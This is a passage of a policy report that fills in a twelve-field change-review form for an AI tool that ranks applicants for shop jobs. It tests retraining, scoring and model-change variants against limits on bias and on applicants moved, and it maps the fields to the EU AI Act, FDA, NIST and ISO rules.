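The same trial could measure the harm from copied answers. Within the third group, half the teams would receive each new form filled in with the previous version's answers, and half would receive it with the outdated answers cleared. Some of the planted changes would make an old answer false, for example by switching the alarm to a different laboratory's results. The researchers would count how often someone corrected the answer before signing.

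## One review template filled in for a hiring system

The template below could be tested in a trial of AI review forms. It has twelve fields drawn from the five approaches, filled in for an example from CERRE in which a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The vendor's conformity assessment covers ranking candidates against a defined profile of skills for those jobs.

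The vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The retailer's HR department also changes the tool by retraining the model on new applications and adjusting the scoring through an interface the vendor supplies, so the two companies should fill in one form together. The limits, dates, counts and test results in the example are illustrative. A real form would name people where the example gives job titles.

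### The completed form

| Field | What to write | Entry for the hiring tool (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version and baseline | The version in use, everything that can change its behaviour, the assessed purpose, and the version for comparison | Version 3.0, which is also the baseline; its model, prompt, scoring weights and cut-off of 70 points; entry-level shop jobs only |
| 2. Permitted changes | Each change, and who may start it | Four kinds, in the next table |
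| 3. Limits | The worst acceptable result, set before the test | At least 72% of suitable applicants shortlisted; an impact ratio of at least 0.90 for each group; full review if over 5% of applicants move onto or off the shortlist |
| 4. Evidence | The tests for each change, with a link to the results | In the next table |
| 5. Custody of test data | Who holds the cases, who has seen them and how often staff have used them | A risk team outside HR holds 2,000 stored applications; developers see only "pass" or "fail" |
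| 6. Live measures | What staff measure in use, how often, and the alarm value | Impact ratio over three months, with an alarm below 0.80; a nightly rerun of 100 other stored applications, with an alarm if five or more change |
| 7. Review triggers | Events and values that oblige someone to reassess the tool | Either alarm, a new type of job or data, a new underlying model, or ten complaints in a month |
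| 8. Rollback | The version to return to, the time needed, and the fallback | The previous version within one working day; otherwise recruiters read the applications themselves |
| 9. Approver and person able to stop it | Two people, each with a deputy | The head of risk approves; the recruitment manager can stop the tool; both must agree to restart it |
| 10. Log | What staff can reconstruct, and for how long | Each applicant's score, outcome, version and settings; every change, test and override; kept for 18 months |
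| 11. Parties to notify | Who must hear of a change or fault, and how soon | The other company within one day; applicants before use; authorities by the legal deadline |
| 12. Expiry date | When the approval lapses without a new signature | Twelve months after signature |

Fields 2 to 4 need more detail, because each permitted change has its own limits and tests.

| Permitted change | Who may start it | Limit on the change | Evidence before use |
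|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer applications | The retailer's HR analyst, up to four times a year | Same type of data and same training method | New version and baseline on the 2,000 stored applications and 500 recent ones, by group |
| New scoring weights | The recruitment manager | No weight moves more than 5 percentage points from the baseline | Count of applicants who join or leave the shortlist, by group |
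| New cut-off | The recruitment manager | Between 65 and 75 points | The same count |
| New underlying model | The vendor, with 60 days' notice | A named model that the vendor has already tested | All the tests above, five times over because answers can vary |

Anything else needs a fresh review, including ranking staff for promotion or analysing applicants' videos. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, so a video feature that rated applicants' enthusiasm could be illegal however well it performed.

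### Reasons for the less obvious entries

CERRE suggests sorting changes by whether they happen in the model, the surrounding tools and prompts, the safeguards, or the organisation. The template's first field should cover all four. A retailer that halves the number of recruiters who check the rankings has changed how the tool works in practice, although the software is the same.

The live alarm is looser than the limit for tests because different people apply each month. Suppose 1,000 people apply each month, half of them women, and the tool shortlists 20% of men and 19% of women, a true ratio of 0.95. The monthly ratio would fall below 0.80 by chance about 9% of the time, giving the retailer a 68% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Using three-month figures cuts that chance to about 4%, but makes the alarm slower. If the true ratio fell to 0.75, the alarm would still miss the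 fall about one time in five, even with a full three months of data.

The tests use stored applications because a live trial raises a legal problem. Software companies often send some users to a new version and compare the results, but CERRE notes that the law might treat such a trial as deployment of the modified system. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows real-world testing of high-risk systems, but requires a testing plan, registration and informed consent. Applicants may not feel free to refuse consent to an employer that is deciding whether to interview them.

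Custody is hardest to arrange for the most sensitive data. To check for bias between ethnic groups, the retailer needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as a special category of personal data. Article 4a, which the July 2026 amendments added, lets providers and deployers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias, under strict conditions. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and must not give other parties access to it. The deletion rule makes it harder to keep a fixed test set that staff can rerun for years. The access rule also seems to prevent the retailer from handing the data to an outside auditor. As a partial solution, the auditor could write the test, watch the risk team run it, and take away only the totals.

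Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the retailer keeps them for only six months, an auditor who comes once a year could find that half the year's records have gone. Rejected applicants may also need the older records. Article 86 will give people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and the retailer can't explain a decision reliably if it doesn't know which version and cut-off applied on the day it was made. Keeping logs for eighteen months covers a yearly audit and the time to finish it, although data protection law may require a shorter period or the removal of names.

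### Counterparts in four sets of rules

The next table gives the nearest counterpart to each field, or a dash where none is close. Article numbers follow the amended AI Act as Osborne Clarke set it out on 30 July 2026. The FDA column names the relevant part of a predetermined change control plan. The NIST column covers only the framework's Manage function, and its numbers follow the order of items in NIST's *Manage*. For ISO/IEC 42001, the table gives the subject but not the clause number, which is in the standard itself.

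| Field | FDA plan | AI Act | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | What an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Version and baseline | The authorised device | Annex IV, 1(a) | 4.3 | System documentation | An export of the live settings, to compare with the form |
| 2. Permitted changes | Description of modifications | Art. 13(3)(c); Annex IV, 2(f) | 4.1 | Control of planned changes | All change requests, including refusals |
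| 3. Limits | Performance evaluation | Art. 9(8) | 1.2 | Risk criteria | Proof that the limits predate the results |
| 4. Evidence | Performance evaluation | Annex IV, 2(g) | 4.3 | Verification and validation | Signed test reports, and a rerun of one test |
| 5. Custody of test data | Data management | Arts. 4a and 10 | 4.1 | Data quality and origin | Access records for the test set |
| 6. Live measures | Update procedures | Arts. 26(5) and 72 | 4.1 | Monitoring in operation | Raw counts, to recalculate one figure |
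| 7. Review triggers | Retraining | Arts. 12(2)(a) and 43(4) | 2.4 | New risk assessment after significant change | One past alarm and what staff did |
| 8. Rollback | Update procedures | Arts. 15(4) and 20(1) | 2.4 | Action against unintended effects | A timed practice rollback |
| 9. Approver and person able to stop it | — | Arts. 14(4), 17(1)(m) and 26(2) | 1.1 and 2.4 | Roles and authorities | A case in which either person said no |
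| 10. Log | Documentation of each change | Arts. 12, 19 and 26(6); Annex IV, 6 | 4.3 | Event logs | One applicant's result, traced from start to finish |
| 11. Parties to notify | Update procedures | Arts. 20, 26 and 73 | 4.3 | Communication of incidents | Dated copies of notices |
| 12. Expiry date | — | — | — | Risk assessment at planned intervals | The last renewal, with reasons |

Some of these matches are loose. On custody, NIST suggests tracking changes to datasets after deletion or correction requests, which matters if an applicant asks the retailer to erase a stored application. NIST doesn't suggest hiding the cases from developers. On rollback, the AI Act mentions backup plans and requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, but it doesn't require anyone to keep an earlier version.

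Article 12(2)(a) requires logs that help to identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. Logging only the scores would not be enough for this tool, because a recruiter could change the cut-off without the log showing it. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools. The retailer may need to rearrange field 6 to match the template.

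The expiry date has the weakest legal basis. Under Article 44, a certificate from a notified body lasts at most four years for the category of systems that includes hiring tools. But the makers of hiring tools assess their own products, so they have no certificate to expire. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, and says the benefit must be weighed against the extra work. An expiry date would give the retailer such a check without a change in the law.

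The deadlines for notifying people depend on the event. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and it must tell workers' representatives and affected staff before it uses such a system at the workplace. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination by the tool could qualify. The retailer would then have to inform the vendor immediately, followed by the authorities, and the vendor must normally report within 15 days. If the vendor also developed the underlying model, its report would generally go to the EU's AI Office.

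### Using the tool for every job

In CERRE's first variant, the retailer keeps the same software and data but applies the tool to all its vacancies. Under Field 1, the approval covers only entry-level shop jobs, so the recruitment manager keeps the tool off the other vacancies while the risk team collects test cases for them.

Suppose the team starts with 200 old applications for warehouse supervisor, of which recruiters judged 30 suitable. The tool shortlists 12 of the 30, or 40%, compared with 75% for shop jobs. Even with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval of 25% to 58% is entirely below the shop figure. The skills profile probably rewards experience with customers that a warehouse supervisor doesn't need. The retailer can keep reading supervisor applications by hand, or ask the vendor to assess a version for the new job.

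The law is unclear about whether the wider use changes the assessed purpose, because Annex III's recruitment entry covers both shop workers and supervisors. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose depends on the vendor's instructions, technical documents, and promotional and sales materials. A brochure that offers the tool "for all your hiring" could therefore support a wider reading of that purpose than the skills profile does.

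The retailer should wait even if it hasn't settled this question, because Article 26 separately requires deployers to take measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. If the instructions cover only entry-level jobs, using the tool for supervisors could break that rule even if the change is not substantial.

If the change is substantial and the retailer becomes the provider, the amended Article 25(2) entitles the retailer to the vendor's technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The exemption for vendors that forbid customers from turning a product into a high-risk system does not seem to apply, because this tool was high-risk from the start.

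### Retraining on the last twelve months

The remaining variants can use the same 2,000 stored applications, half from men and half from women. Recruiters who had not seen the tool's scores judged 400 of the applicants suitable. The table gives illustrative results.

| Version | Suitable applicants shortlisted (of 400) | Men shortlisted (of 1,000) | Women shortlisted (of 1,000) | Impact ratio | Applicants who joined or left the shortlist |
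|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 300 (75%) | 200 | 190 | 0.95 | |
| Retrained model | 312 (78%) | 205 | 170 | 0.83 | 75 (3.8%) |
| New weights and cut-off of 60 | 352 (88%) | 350 | 280 | 0.80 | 260 (13%) |
| New underlying model | 328 (82%) | 198 | 188 | 0.95 | 220 (11%) |

Retraining is a permitted change, so whether the retrained model replaces version 3.0 depends on the limits in field 3. The retrained model finds more suitable people and stays below the 5% cap on movement, but its impact ratio is under 0.90, so it fails and version 3.0 stays in use. Thirty women left the shortlist and ten joined it. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.2% of the time if moves in both directions were equally likely.

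The analyst should next check where the training data came from. The retailer knows how well people performed only if it interviewed or hired them, and the tool helped to choose those people. If version 3.0 ranked women with career breaks too low, few of them reached an interview, and the data used for retraining contained little evidence that they would have done well. If a system continues to learn, Article 15(4) requires its maker to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible. The retailer could help by interviewing, say, 20 randomly chosen applicants a month from below the cut-off. It would spend some time on weaker candidates, but it would learn which applicants the tool wrongly rejects.

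The exception in Article 43(4) for systems that "continue to learn" clearly fits a tool that updates itself, but it may not cover one that an HR analyst retrains by hand. The exception for planned changes in Article 3(23) has no such restriction. The vendor should therefore describe the retraining and its limits in the technical documentation, and a change within those limits should then not count as substantial. If the retailer released a version outside those limits, the change would be unplanned, and the law gives no figure for how large a shift in outcomes between men and women would make it substantial.

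### New scoring weights and a lower cut-off

In the third variant, the recruitment manager raises the weight on previous shop experience from 30% to 34% and lowers the cut-off from 70 to 60. The new weight is within its limit, but the new cut-off is not. Under field 2, the manager therefore can't make the change alone, and the head of risk has to order a new review.

The change adds 240 people to the shortlist, but only 90 of them are women. If managers still interview only 390 people, chosen at random from the longer list, they will meet about 173 women instead of 190. The reviewer therefore needs to know how many people the retailer will interview, as well as how many it will shortlist. The manager could next test a cut-off of 66, which might pass.

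The vendor can enforce the limits in this field by building them into the interface. If the slider for the cut-off only moves between 65 and 75, nobody has to remember the rule. Each saved setting should also create a new version number, because two branches of the retailer with different cut-offs are using different systems.

It is unclear whether a customer who moves a control the vendor provided has changed the system in the legal sense. The vendor foresaw that customers would move the slider, but it may never have tested a cut-off of 60. If that setting counts as a substantial modification, the retailer could become the provider by using an ordinary feature. The vendor should test both ends of each setting's range before release and state the tested range in the instructions.

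### A new underlying model

In the fourth variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model under the tool with a newer one. The new model finds more suitable applicants and leaves the impact ratio unchanged, so it meets both performance limits. But 220 people join or leave the shortlist, more than twice the number that the cap allows without a full review. Field 3 again determines the outcome, but this time the change goes to reviewers instead of being rejected.

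Recruiters would read those 220 applications without knowing which version favored which applicant. They might find that the new model makes better choices, or that it rewards fluent writing, which stacking shelves doesn't require. If the head of risk approves the model, the vendor updates the accuracy figures that Article 15 requires in the instructions. If the work takes three weeks of the 60-day notice period, about five weeks remain to find another arrangement before the change.

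If the vendor gives no notice of a new model, the nightly rerun in field 6 is the first check that could catch the change. If one of the 100 applications normally changes from night to night because the model's answers vary, an alarm set at five changes would go off falsely about once a year. A new model that moved 11% of applicants would set it off on the first night about 99% of the time. Staff should not use these 100 applications for approval tests, since the vendor's system sees them every night.

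If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the retailer has to use the fallback in field 8, in which recruiters read the applications themselves. NIST suggests treating an irregular release schedule, sparse documentation and poor change management as warning signs in a supplier. A retailer can check for all three before signing a contract. Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on them, such as the vendor.

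As CERRE notes, vendors can choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. A vendor could write that it may adopt any newer model from the same supplier, then argue that it had planned every replacement. Such a broad statement fits poorly with Annex IV, which requires a "detailed description" of planned changes and of how the system will stay compliant. Naming the model and the agreed tests comes much closer to meeting this requirement, although the law doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

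### Which fields each approach needs most

A supporter of any one approach would fill in some fields carefully and might leave others nearly empty.

| Approach | Essential fields | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh review of each significant change | Version and baseline; evidence; review triggers | The reviewer has to recognise a significant change and test it |
| Plan approved in advance | Permitted changes; limits; evidence; custody of test data | The reviewer won't see each update, so the tests have to be settled and protected |
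| Certified organisation and named people | Approver and person able to stop it; log; parties to notify | The assessor examines who decides and whether staff follow the procedure |
| Continuous measurement | Live measures; review triggers; rollback | A measurement protects applicants only if someone acts on it |
| Repeated outside audits | Version and baseline; custody of test data; log; expiry date | The auditor has to reconstruct past decisions and return on time |

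Each of the five approaches needs at most four of the twelve fields, and no field is essential to all five. A retailer should still complete all twelve, as the variants show. The limits catch the unfair retrained model but not a supplier's unannounced replacement, which only the live measures would reveal. The live measures would take up to three months to reveal a badly chosen cut-off, which the list of permitted changes blocks at once.

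A small retailer with one analyst might not manage the whole form at first. It should start with the version, the log, the rollback and the person who can stop the tool, because staff can add better tests later but can't reconstruct missing logs.

### Problems that a complete form would miss

The form treats the recruiters' judgement as the right answer. If the recruiters undervalue older applicants, a tool that copies them will score well on finding suitable people. The impact ratio might reveal the problem, but only if the retailer calculates it by age group. Even then, the ratio can't show whether the skills profile measures what makes a good shop worker.

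Small groups are another gap in the review. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 applicants use a wheelchair, and an update cuts the number of them shortlisted from eight to five. If three left the shortlist and none joined it, the change could easily be chance, but it could also be serious discrimination. The team should read those applications instead of waiting for more data. It would also have to follow the rules on sensitive data, because disability is health information.

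One employer's form can't show what happens across employers. If ten retailers use the same underlying model, an applicant it misjudges may be turned down by all ten, even though each retailer's figures look acceptable. To find this, the vendor, a regulator or researchers would have to compare results across employers.

The form would not tell applicants much either, because it is an internal document. The public EU database will contain the tool's purpose, a basic account of how it works and the instructions for use, which must include accuracy figures and planned changes. The Act does not require the vendor to publish the log of actual changes or each version's test results in the database. A rejected applicant could learn that the vendor planned to retrain the model, but not that the retrained version shortlisted fewer women.
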